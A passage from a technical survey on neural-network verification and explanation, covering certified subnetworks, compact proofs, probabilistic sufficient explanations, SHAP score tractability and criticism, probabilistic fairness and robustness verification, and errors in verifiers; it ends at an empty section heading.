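| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The subnetworks with proofs are all robust by construction. This guarantee requires between one and three extra components on average, so adding a few is often enough to turn an unreliable subnetwork into a certified one, although finding them takes thousands of times as long.

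The results for patching robustness are similar. On CIFAR-10, 46% of the subnetworks found by setting other components to zero were robust to different replacement values, as were 33% of those found by setting them to average values. Certified subnetworks were about the same size, with 66 filters compared with 65 and 64, but each took 90 minutes to find. On MNIST, the certified subnetworks were smaller than the others, with 17 units instead of 19 or 20.

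In Hadad and colleagues' results, between a tenth and a half of the subnetworks found by sampling remained robust throughout regions of ordinary size. The results therefore do not support their statement, as a general one, that even infinitesimal changes break these subnetworks, but they do show that agreement on samples is weak evidence of agreement nearby.

A certificate also guarantees only that the subnetwork's scores stay close to the full network's. To learn what the components compute or why they produce the right answer, a researcher still has to study the remaining 16 units or 30 filters.

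### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

In another line of work, researchers identify a network's mechanism and then use it to shorten a proof about the network's accuracy. The length of the proof and the strength of its conclusion indicate how well they understand the network.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. In the main version, a one-layer transformer with a single attention head receives four numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which is close to 100%, but requires no understanding of the model. It also becomes impractical for longer inputs, since ten numbers allow about 10¹⁸ combinations.

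The models find the maximum using an attention head that gives larger numbers more weight. Each number raises its own output score in proportion to its weight. A shorter proof can use this to check large groups of inputs together. For each possible maximum, it calculates the least attention the maximum could receive and the most that the other numbers could do to favour a wrong answer. If the maximum still has the highest score, the model is correct on every input in the group. If not, the proof has to count the whole group as wrong, even if the model gets most of it right. The lower bound on accuracy is therefore valid but can be below the model's actual accuracy.

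Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to 151 models trained from different random starting points. One strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, so the length of its proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the input is. It guaranteed accuracy above 90% on average. Strategies whose proofs grow more slowly than the cube guaranteed little more than 80% at best. Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, but the bounds weakened less when the proof relied on a more faithful description of the mechanism.

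The main obstacle is accounting for the parts of the weights that the description leaves out. A trained weight matrix consists of a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", plus many small deviations that seem to have no structure. In the actual model, these deviations largely cancel. Tracking each one would make the proof long, so a short proof has to use a bound that covers the worst case, in which they all add up. For example, 100 independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 1. Each layer also passes its errors to the next, so the bound quickly becomes useless as layers are added.

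These transformers also lacked the layers of non-linear units that make up much of a normal transformer. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined one-layer transformers that include these units. The transformers add two numbers and return the remainder after division by a fixed number. The researchers found that the non-linear units together approximate an integral, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This description lets them bound the output of the non-linear layer without running it on every possible input.

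In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used a compact proof to test competing explanations. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a third. There are 120 rearrangements, so checking all 14,400 pairs is easy, and they used the proof only to measure how much an explanation captures. With their own explanation, the proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

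A low bound may mean that the explanation is false or that the worst-case estimate of the deviations is too pessimistic, and the bound alone does not show which. Someone also has to discover the mechanism before writing the proof, whereas a verifier requires only the network and the property. So far, these proofs cover one-layer models on tasks with an exactly defined correct answer, which open-ended writing does not have.

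## Probabilistic explanations and feature scores

An abductive explanation (AXp) has to guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, so one rare exception can force another feature into it. A probabilistic explanation allows some exceptions. For a classifier κ, an input v and a threshold δ, a set S of features is δ-sufficient if a random input x that agrees with v on S gets the same prediction with probability at least δ:

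P(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ.

If every input has a positive probability, setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary definition of a sufficient set.

The table shows the probability of admission when we know only some features of the all-true applicant. The four features are independent and have the same probabilities as before.

| Known features | Probability of admission |
|---|---|
| None | 0.474 |
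| F | 0.348 |
| E | 0.79 |
| E and F | 0.58 |
| W, G or both, with or without F | 0.6 |
| E and at least one of W and G, with or without F | 1 |

With δ = 0.75, {E} is a probabilistic explanation, because 79% of the applicants who pass the exam get in. Her AXps, {E, W} and {E, G}, each include a second feature. If δ were 0.474 or less, the empty set would be enough, and she would learn nothing from the explanation.

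### Why deleting features one at a time can fail

Adding F to {E} lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.58, because first-time applicants also need experience or high grades. An ordinary sufficient set, by contrast, stays sufficient when a feature is added, and the deletion algorithm relies on this.

Suppose the algorithm looks for a minimal set with δ = 0.75 and tries to free the features in the order E, W, G, F. It keeps E, since the probability would otherwise fall to 0.6, and frees W. It then keeps G, because {E, F} reaches only 0.58. Finally it frees F and returns {E, G}. This set is not minimal, because {E} alone is enough. The algorithm kept G only because F was still fixed when it tried to free G.

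A second pass would remove G, but repeated passes can fail too. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features and all eight inputs equally likely. The tree accepts an input unless exactly two features are true. For the input with all three true, fixing all three features guarantees acceptance. Fixing any one or two of them gives an acceptance probability of 1/2, but fixing none gives 5/8. With δ = 5/8, the algorithm cannot remove any single feature from the full set, although the empty set qualifies.

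### How hard the search is

Decision trees are among the easiest models to explain with ordinary AXps. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set for every tree and every δ below 1. Finding the smallest such set is hard for every fixed δ, including 1.

For the first result, they build a tree from a formula so that the probability of a positive decision equals the expected share of clauses that a random completion satisfies. It is NP-hard to decide whether one can erase some of the assigned values without lowering this share, even with two literals per clause. They leave open whether subset-minimal sets are also hard to find when δ is fixed in advance.

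They also identify two easier cases. In the first, each subtree shares at most a constant number of features with the rest of the tree. An algorithm can then work upwards from the leaves and store the best probability for each number of fixed features and each choice of which shared features to fix. The admissions tree tests every feature only once, so its subtrees share no features with the rest of the tree.

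The second case is a monotone model for which counting the accepted inputs is fast. The admissions rule becomes monotone if we replace F with its opposite, "has applied before". The all-true applicant has not applied before, which counts against her. Freeing this feature can only raise her probability of admission, so we free it first. The remaining features all favour admission, so fixing one never lowers the probability, and ordinary deletion works again.

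For other trees, Arenas and colleagues turn the search into a SAT problem. If the fixed features do not rule out a leaf, 2ᵏ completions reach it, where k is the number of free features that the path to it does not test. The formula contains a Boolean circuit that adds these completion counts and compares the total with the threshold.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) treats sufficient and contrastive explanations in a single framework. A set of features is a contrastive δ-explanation if redrawing them while keeping the others fixed changes the prediction with probability at least δ. Here too, adding a feature to the set can lower the probability. The all-true applicant is rejected with probability 0.652 when we redraw E, W and G, but with probability 0.526 when we also redraw F, because she may then become a repeat applicant.

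They also study global explanations of the whole classifier. We pick a random applicant, keep the features in S and redraw the rest. The global value of S is the average probability that the decision stays the same. It is 0.501 for the empty set, 0.801 for {E} and 0.854 for {E, F}. Fixing F as well as E therefore raises the probability on average, although it lowers it for the all-true applicant. For a repeat applicant who passed the exam, knowing F makes admission certain, which outweighs the loss for first-time applicants.

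Bassan and colleagues prove that the global value never falls when S grows, so one can find a subset-minimal global explanation of a decision tree in polynomial time. The same holds for any model, including a neural network, if the distribution is a fixed data set. In that setting, they also obtain a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For single decisions, they show that no such bounded approximation is possible, even under very simple assumptions. The efficient methods can therefore identify the features the classifier relies on overall, but not explain why it admitted a particular applicant.

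### SHAP scores

Many users want a number for each feature instead of a set. The most popular method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on Shapley values from game theory. In 1953, Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. One needs a function v that gives the value of every set of players. The players then join in a random order, and each receives the average amount by which their arrival changes the value. For n players, player i receives

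φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S ranges over all sets without i. This is the only division that satisfies certain axioms of fairness.

In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the expected prediction given the values of the features in S. For the admissions classifier, the expected prediction is the probability of admission, so the first table lists these values. The four features can arrive in 24 orders. The table shows how each feature changes the expected prediction when it arrives, with the number of orders in brackets.

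| Feature | Changes | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.316 (6), 0.232 (2), 0.4 (16) | 0.365 |
| W | 0.126 (6), 0.21 (2), 0.252 (2), 0.42 (2), 0 (12) | 0.105 |
| G | The same as for W | 0.105 |
| F | −0.126 (6), −0.21 (2), 0 (16) | −0.049 |

F comes first in six orders and lowers the expected prediction from 0.474 to 0.348. In two orders, only E comes before it, and F lowers the expected prediction from 0.79 to 0.58. In the other 16, W or G is already known, and F makes no difference. The average change is (6 × (−0.126) + 2 × (−0.21)) / 24 = −0.049.

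The four scores add up to 0.526, the difference between her prediction, 1, and the average prediction, 0.474. The scores always add up to this difference because every order starts with no known features and ends with all of them.

### When exact scores are tractable

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so computing every v(S) separately quickly becomes impractical as n grows. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that this is unnecessary when the features are independent, because computing all the SHAP scores is then as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as computing the model's expected prediction.

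One direction follows from the sum of the scores. For the other, we choose a number z > 0. Independently for each feature, we set it to the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise draw it as usual. The expected prediction is then a weighted average of the values v(S), in which each set S has weight z^|S| / (1 + z)ⁿ. Repeating this with n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, whose solution gives the total value of all sets of each size. The score of feature i requires only these totals, computed over the other features, once with feature i true and once with it false.

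A decomposable and deterministic circuit computes each expectation in one pass. For example, if we know E and F are true, the three branches of the compiled admissions rule contribute 0 (for ¬F), 0.4 (for F ∧ W) and 0.6 × 0.3 (for F ∧ ¬W ∧ G), which add up to 0.58, as in the table. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that computing exact SHAP scores takes polynomial time on such circuits when the features are independent, and that it is #P-hard if the circuit lacks either property.

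The next table also includes results from *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). All of them assume independent features.

| Model | Exact SHAP scores |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Decomposable and deterministic circuit | Polynomial time |
| Logistic regression | #P-hard |
| Neural network, with ReLU or sigmoid units | Computationally hard |
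| Random forest or boosted trees as a classifier | Computationally hard |

Linear and logistic regression differ only in the last step, where logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. The SHAP scores of a weighted sum of models are the weighted sums of the models' scores, so they are easy to compute if each model's scores are. SHAP scores for the summed output of many trees are therefore also easy to compute. Converting that sum into a class or a probability makes exact SHAP scores hard to compute.

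Real features are seldom independent. If work experience and high grades tend to occur together, learning that an applicant has experience also raises her expected grades, so W's score includes some of G's effect. Circuits can still compute the expected prediction for any one set of known features if the model and the distribution are compatible. Vergari and colleagues show, for instance, that a sum of decision trees has a circuit that is compatible with every smooth and decomposable distribution. *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation* (Yang, 2026) also lists compatible circuits among the tractable cases for checking δ-sufficiency, but the paper is a short research plan without experiments.

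SHAP, however, averages over all sets of features. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this is intractable even for trivial classifiers if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. Any single expectation is easy to compute under such a distribution, which is a small mixture, so the hardness must come from the averaging. Computing exact SHAP scores is also #P-hard under the empirical distribution of a data set. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no repair can make a well-known polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees by Lundberg and others always give exact scores in this setting.

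Some variants of SHAP avoid conditional probabilities. One samples the unknown features independently of the known ones, and another sets the unknown features to fixed baseline values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* proves that these variants are also hard to compute for a range of neural networks and tree ensembles. Most users therefore rely on estimates.

### Does a non-zero score mean that a feature matters?

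F occurs in none of the all-true applicant's AXps, so it is irrelevant to her admission in the logical sense, but its SHAP score is −0.049. Marques-Silva and Huang regard such cases as a flaw in SHAP itself, which would remain even if the tool computed every score exactly. They call scores misleading if an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score or a relevant one gets zero.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more striking example with two yes-or-no features, where all four inputs are equally likely:

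| First feature | Second feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the prediction, and the second is irrelevant. However, the first feature's SHAP score is 0 and the second's is 0.25. Adding the first feature before the second raises the expected prediction from the average of 0.75 to 1. Adding it after the second lowers the expected prediction from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

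Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to the use of expected values. The last two rows contain predictions for inputs unlike the one being explained, yet these predictions affect its scores and can be chosen to make the scores almost anything. The problem also occurs without artificial numerical outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a Boolean function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous regression models with misleading scores.

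Another reading is that SHAP measures something different from logical relevance. Van den Broeck and colleagues describe a SHAP score as a feature's influence on the outcome, averaged over contexts in which different features are already known. On this reading, the score of −0.049 is correct and useful. The college admits 34.8% of first-time applicants and 60% of the others, so being a first-time applicant lowers the chance of admission. This does not conflict with the fact that F cannot help to guarantee admission.

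An early paper by the critics, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), answers this objection by arguing that a feature can be of paramount importance for a prediction and still get a score of 0, and that no meaning given to the scores could then keep them from misleading people. The second claim is too strong, because "the average influence is zero" is a clear and true statement about the first feature in the example above. But the example does refute a common interpretation of the scores. Earlier work on Shapley values, cited by Marques-Silva and colleagues, takes a score of 0 to mean that a feature contributed nothing.

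Users of SHAP have also defended it on practical grounds. Those quoted by Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge the reported limitations but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and want the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP to be reassessed. Citations cannot show that a score means what its users think. But the critics built their examples to produce misleading scores, so the examples prove that the problem exists, not how often it affects models in use.

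SHAP scores also depend on the numbers used to code classes that have no numerical order. If a bank codes "declined", "small loan" and "large loan" as 0, 1 and 2, changing the last code to 10 changes the scores, even though the decisions stay the same. Explaining the probability of one class at a time avoids this problem.

### Scores based on sufficient sets

Marques-Silva emphasises that the fault lies in the choice of game, not in Shapley values themselves. He and his colleagues keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orderings where adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. Shapley and Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, giving a voter credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

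A set is sufficient for the all-true applicant if it contains E and at least one of W and G. E completes such a set whenever W or G comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. W completes one only if it comes after E and before G, and G only if it comes after E and before W. Each of these happens in a sixth of the orders.

| Feature | SHAP | Score based on sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
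| E | 0.365 | 0.667 |
| W | 0.105 | 0.167 |
| G | 0.105 | 0.167 |
| F | −0.049 | 0 |

In Létoffé and colleagues' example, the first feature now gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. More generally, a feature's score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also do not depend on how the classes are coded.

The new scores are never negative, so they cannot show that being a first-time applicant counted against her. They also ignore probabilities, so E's score would be two thirds whether 60% or 99% of applicants pass the exam. They therefore summarize her AXps and cannot replace a measure of average influence.

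Computing feature scores exactly can be harder than finding one AXp. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies similar scores for answers to database queries, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. A score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would reveal which features are relevant, so computing it is also NP-hard for these classifiers.

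Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate the scores by sampling random orders. Their program, nuSHAP, uses an existing algorithm that keeps the error of an estimate below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its estimate is always 0. A relevant feature can also get an estimate of 0 if it rarely completes a sufficient set.

Each sampled order requires several sufficiency checks, which would take too long for a complex model. In that case, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs and treats a set as sufficient if no sampled input that agrees with it has a different prediction. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample. If the sample contains no first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither experience nor high grades, {E} looks sufficient, and W and G both get a score of 0.

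The researchers compared how nuSHAP and SHAP ranked features on ten tabular data sets and on MNIST digits. Their overlap measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris data, which have only four features, but below 0.2 on two data sets with 85 and 166 features, and about 0 on MNIST. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong a claim for the smallest data sets. The low overlap elsewhere confirms that the choice of game matters in practice, but it does not show which ranking is better, because the two scores measure different things.

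A better test would be whether the scores help people. Bassan and colleagues cite several studies in which people predicted a model's output more accurately after seeing sufficient or contrastive sets than after additive scores. This evidence favours showing people the sets themselves, but it doesn't establish whether scores computed from those sets would help them more than SHAP scores do.

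## Computing how often a property holds

A single counterexample rules out a worst-case proof, even if that input almost never occurs. Some requirements are therefore certain to fail, such as the requirement that no small change to any possible input may alter the classification. A classifier that sorts numerical inputs into two classes has a border between them, and inputs right beside the border change class when they move slightly. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, point out that no such classifier can meet this requirement if even a tiny share of the inputs lies near the border.

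They also computed how often a small network's prediction changes within a distance of 0.2 from each of 100 test points. For 72 points it never changed. For 16 it changed with a probability below 10%, and for the other 12 the probability was higher. A yes-or-no verifier would report all 28 of these points as not robust.

Probabilistic verification computes or bounds the probability that a property holds when the inputs follow a stated distribution. The user specifies the distribution, a condition on the inputs, a requirement on the outputs and a threshold k, and the verifier checks whether

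P(requirement holds | condition holds) ≥ k.

Computing how often a property holds is harder in theory than finding a counterexample, because it involves counting. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* that the problem is #P-hard even for binarised networks with all inputs equally likely.

### Fairness as a comparison of two probabilities

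Some properties are themselves statements about probabilities. Demographic parity, for example, requires a classifier to accept members of two groups at similar rates. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes 0.8 as a common minimum for the ratio of the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to the other group's.

In the admissions example with independent features, 60% of applicants pass the exam, and 58% of the first-time applicants who pass it get in. So

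P(admit | F) = 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348 and P(admit | ¬F) = 0.6.

The gap is 0.252 and the ratio is 0.58, so the classifier fails the test.

A classifier can also fail without using the protected feature, for example by requiring both a passed exam and work experience. If 20% of first-time applicants and 60% of repeat applicants have experience, this rule admits 12% of the first group and 36% of the second.

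Morettin and colleagues observed this effect in a network that predicts income from working hours, experience and hourly wage. They generated two sets of artificial data, one of which gave women lower wages. The network reached about 90% accuracy on both, yet in each case it had a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed. When trained on the biased data, its demographic parity fell sharply as training went on, although sex was not among the inputs. When trained on the unbiased data, it broke the rule that a higher feature value should raise the output. These violations involved one of the three features and covered 20% of the input space.

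### Counting inputs of binarised networks

If all inputs are equally likely yes-or-no vectors, the probability that a property holds is the number of inputs with the property divided by the total number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues get exact counts for binarised networks by building decision diagrams. Building the diagram takes most of the time, and the rest usually takes less than 10 seconds.

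Baluta and colleagues accept an approximate count to handle larger sets of inputs. Their program, NPAQ, first turns each unit into the condition that at least k of its literals are true, then turns that condition into clauses. The second step adds auxiliary variables, some of which can take either value for the same input, so the program must count each combination of input values only once. An approximate model counter then splits the solutions at random into buckets of roughly equal size. A SAT solver lists the solutions in one bucket, and the counter multiplies that count by the number of buckets. If one of 2²⁰ buckets contains 40 solutions, the estimate is about 42 million.

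The estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. With the default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, it is off by at most a factor of 1.8 in at least 80% of runs. Baluta and colleagues applied NPAQ to 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, producing 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. Most failures came from the deepest networks, which had three hidden layers.

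More precise estimates take much longer to compute. For one question about gender and predicted income, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the running time from 16 minutes to more than three hours and changed the estimate by about 9%. But the default guarantee is too weak to support some of the paper's conclusions. Baluta and colleagues report that adversarial training, which adds misleading inputs to the training data, made networks less robust in 11 of 16 comparisons. In 15 of the 16, the two counts differed by less than a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee does not establish which network is more robust. The estimates may well be more accurate than the guarantee requires.

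Some of these counts also did not need a solver. A black-and-white image of 100 pixels has about 75 million variants with exactly five pixels flipped, and a computer can run such a small network on all of them. NPAQ is more useful for the fairness questions, which have 66 yes-or-no inputs and so up to 2⁶⁶ combinations.

### Integrating over regions

Numerical inputs require integrals instead of counts. Weighted model integration extends weighted model counting to formulas that also contain linear arithmetic. Each consistent choice of truth values for the conditions in the formula describes a region with flat sides. The method integrates a weight function w, usually a probability density, over each region μ and adds up the results:

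WMI = Σ_μ ∫_μ w(x) dx.

Let the grade average G in the admissions network be a number from 0 to 1 with density 2(1 − G), so that low averages are more common. The network admits two kinds of first-time applicants who passed the exam:

- those with work experience, whatever their average, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- those without experience whose average exceeds 0.5. The integral of 2(1 − G) from 0.5 to 1 is 0.25, so their probability is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.09

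The total is 0.33. Repeat applicants still get in with probability 0.6, so the gap is 0.27.

Morettin and colleagues encode the network, the property and the input distribution in one formula, which makes the method very general. It can compare a neural network with a random forest, or reason about two copies of a network to measure how often the network breaks monotonicity. The input distribution can itself be a learned model, such as a tree that estimates densities.

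The running time depends on the number of regions and the time per integral, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. The largest test network had three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Within a distance of 0.1 of a test point, first computing bounds on the units cut the average time from 276 to 71 seconds. At a distance of 0.2, the fully robust points took about 100 seconds each. The points that were not robust took 46 minutes on average, even with a version that stops as soon as the probability of a changed prediction passes the threshold. The method is therefore far from handling images.

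### Bounding the probability box by box

The exact probability is often unnecessary. For example, if the first group's rate is between 0.34 and 0.36 and the second's is between 0.59 and 0.61, the ratio of the first to the second is between about 0.56 and 0.61, which is enough to show that it is below 0.8.

PV, a program by Boetius and colleagues, obtains such bounds by branch and bound. It starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and a box that contains all inputs. It then uses bound propagation to check whether the property holds everywhere or nowhere in the box. If the property holds everywhere, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If it holds nowhere, PV subtracts that probability from the upper bound. Otherwise, PV splits the box in two and continues with the boxes that have the highest probability.

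For example, how often does the network give a score of at least 0.2 to first-time applicants who passed the exam but have no experience, if their grade averages are spread evenly from 0 to 1? The score is G − 0.5, so the answer is 0.3. PV would proceed like this:

| Range split | Result for the lower half | Result for the upper half | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Never holds | Undecided | 0 to 0.5 |
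| 0.5 to 1 | Undecided | Always holds | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Never holds | Undecided | 0.25 to 0.375 |

After the second split, PV has already proved that at least 20% of these applicants reach the score. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops, apart from rounding errors, which PV does not address. With suitable rules for splitting, PV eventually decides every question unless the quantity exactly equals the threshold.

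PV uses boxes because their probability is easy to compute for many distributions. The best worst-case verifiers split hidden units instead, but the resulting regions have other shapes, whose probabilities take much longer to compute. Using boxes severely limits the number of inputs PV can handle. Boetius and colleagues tested demographic parity between the sexes for networks with ten hidden units that predict income from census data. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, PV took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs. With eight inputs, which have 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within an hour.

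Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, the time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 units. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so their decision borders may have been just as simple.

They also measured how often three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks violate a safety property when all inputs in a region are equally likely. The table compares PV's bounds with exact results from ProVe_SLR, which other researchers ran on faster hardware, and with upper bounds from ε-ProVe that hold with 99.9% confidence.

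| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 hour | Exact value | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 3.61% in 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 0.73% in 20 s |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min | 4.52% in 57 s |

### Probabilistic circuits as the population or the model

A smooth and decomposable circuit can compute the probability of each of PV's boxes in one evaluation, with each leaf set to the probability of its interval. If the classifier also has a compatible circuit, the two circuits together give the exact acceptance rate without boxes. According to Vergari and colleagues, sums of decision trees have such circuits. For the two-group population of applicants, the probability of having experience or high grades was 0.52, so first-time applicants get in with probability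 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, and the gap is 0.288.

The circuit can also be the model under test, as in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (2022). If a circuit represents the joint distribution of the features and the decision, each group's acceptance rate is a ratio of two marginals. A developer can make the gap between groups zero by using a product node at the root to separate the group from the decision. The two are then independent whatever the weights are. This independence holds only under the circuit's distribution, so the real acceptance rates can still differ.

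### What sampling can do

The obvious alternative is to draw random inputs, run the model and count. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share is within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ, if the number of samples is at least

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this is about 26,500 samples. The number does not depend on the network's size or number of inputs, and we can sample without access to the weights. With that many samples from each group of applicants, we could easily show that the gap exceeds 0.2.

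The number of samples needed grows slowly as the allowed error probability shrinks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018) allowed their sampling program an error probability of only 10⁻¹⁰ on 39 small fairness problems. In the formula above, reducing δ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number of samples from 26,500 to about 119,000.

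Sampling would also work well on the collision-avoidance networks. A million random inputs would give the violation rate of N4,3 to within about 0.04 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, and running a 300-unit network a million times takes seconds. PV's bounds are guaranteed to contain the true rate, but they are still 0.63 points apart after an hour, and few users would need a guarantee for a rate of about 1%.

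Exact or approximate counting has a much stronger advantage over sampling when events are rare. Showing by sampling, with 99.9% confidence, that a failure has a probability below one in a billion requires about 6.9 billion samples without a failure. NPAQ's guarantee is relative, so its estimate is within the same factor of the true value however rare the event is. PV lacks this advantage until its bounds become very narrow.

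The case for a proof is less clear in an audit. A proof does not depend on who drew the samples, which may matter if a company disputes the result, and PV's boxes show which kinds of applicants the model rejects. But an auditor can make the risk of an unlucky result negligible by drawing more samples, and the choice of distribution is usually a much larger source of error.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

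The admissions classifier passes or fails the fairness test depending on what we assume about first-time applicants. In each row of the table, 60% of applicants pass the exam, independently of the other features, so repeat applicants get in with probability 0.6.

| Assumption about first-time applicants | Admitted | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features independent | 0.348 | 0.252 | 0.58 |
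| Equal mix of the two groups | 0.312 | 0.288 | 0.52 |
| Only 20% have experience, 30% have high grades | 0.264 | 0.336 | 0.44 |
| All from the better-qualified group | 0.510 | 0.090 | 0.85 |

Every entry is exact. If the last row describes the assumed population and the third row describes the real one, the verifier certifies a classifier that treats the groups very differently.

Baluta and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to assign a chosen class to any image with a certain pattern. For one network, the attack worked on 77.70% of test images with the pattern but on only about 0.19% of all possible images with it. Most possible images look like noise, so the second figure is a poor measure of the danger to real users. Someone who relied on it would have thought the attack had failed.

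Sampling avoids part of this problem if the samples are real records, because the confidence statement then applies to the population the records came from, without requiring a model of that population. PV and weighted model integration need an explicit distribution. In the income example, Morettin and colleagues learn this distribution from 10,000 records, so errors in the learned distribution carry over to the result.

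If we can bound the error in the distribution, we can widen the result by that bound. Suppose the assumed and true distributions of first-time applicants differ by at most 0.05 in the probability they give to any event. The true admission rate then lies between 0.298 and 0.398, which still fails the test if the rate for repeat applicants is 0.6. For rare events, this correction leaves almost no information. With the same 0.05 bound, a computed failure probability of one in a billion guarantees only that the true probability is at most about 5%.

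## Errors in verifiers and explainers, and proofs that can be checked

A verifier or explainer can produce a "proof" of a false claim for several reasons. These programs are large and contain bugs. They may also use exact real arithmetic although the deployed network rounds every result, or start from a formula that does not match the model or the property the user has in mind.

### Rounding

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in single precision. Suppose a programmer makes the admissions network add 100,000,000 to the score s and then subtract it again. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so a verifier can still prove that the network admits every first-time applicant who passed the exam and has a grade average of at least 0.6. But in single precision, the nearest numbers to 100,000,000 are 8 away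 from it, so adding a score between −1.5 and 0.5 has no effect, and the subtraction leaves exactly 0. Since the network admits only applicants with a positive score, it rejects everybody.

Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, and rounding mostly matters for inputs close to a decision boundary. For these inputs, the result can depend on the order in which a processor adds the terms of a sum, so two machines may classify the same input differently. A margin protects against this. In the original network, all the applicants in the claim score at least 0.1, so the claim holds despite any rounding error below 0.1.

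A verifier also has to control the rounding in its own calculations. Rounding a lower bound up can make it false, so a verifier should round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers describe their verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they do not claim this for GPUs.

### Answering the wrong question

When verifying robustness, an output is forbidden if the second class scores at least as high as the original one, or the third class does, and so on. If somebody writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches only for an image on which every other class scores at least as high as the original. It can then report that a fragile classifier is robust, although every step of its proof is correct.

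Programs may also read the same file differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original format for properties had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and these differed subtly in what they accepted. The 2026 competition introduced a new version of the format with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

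### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

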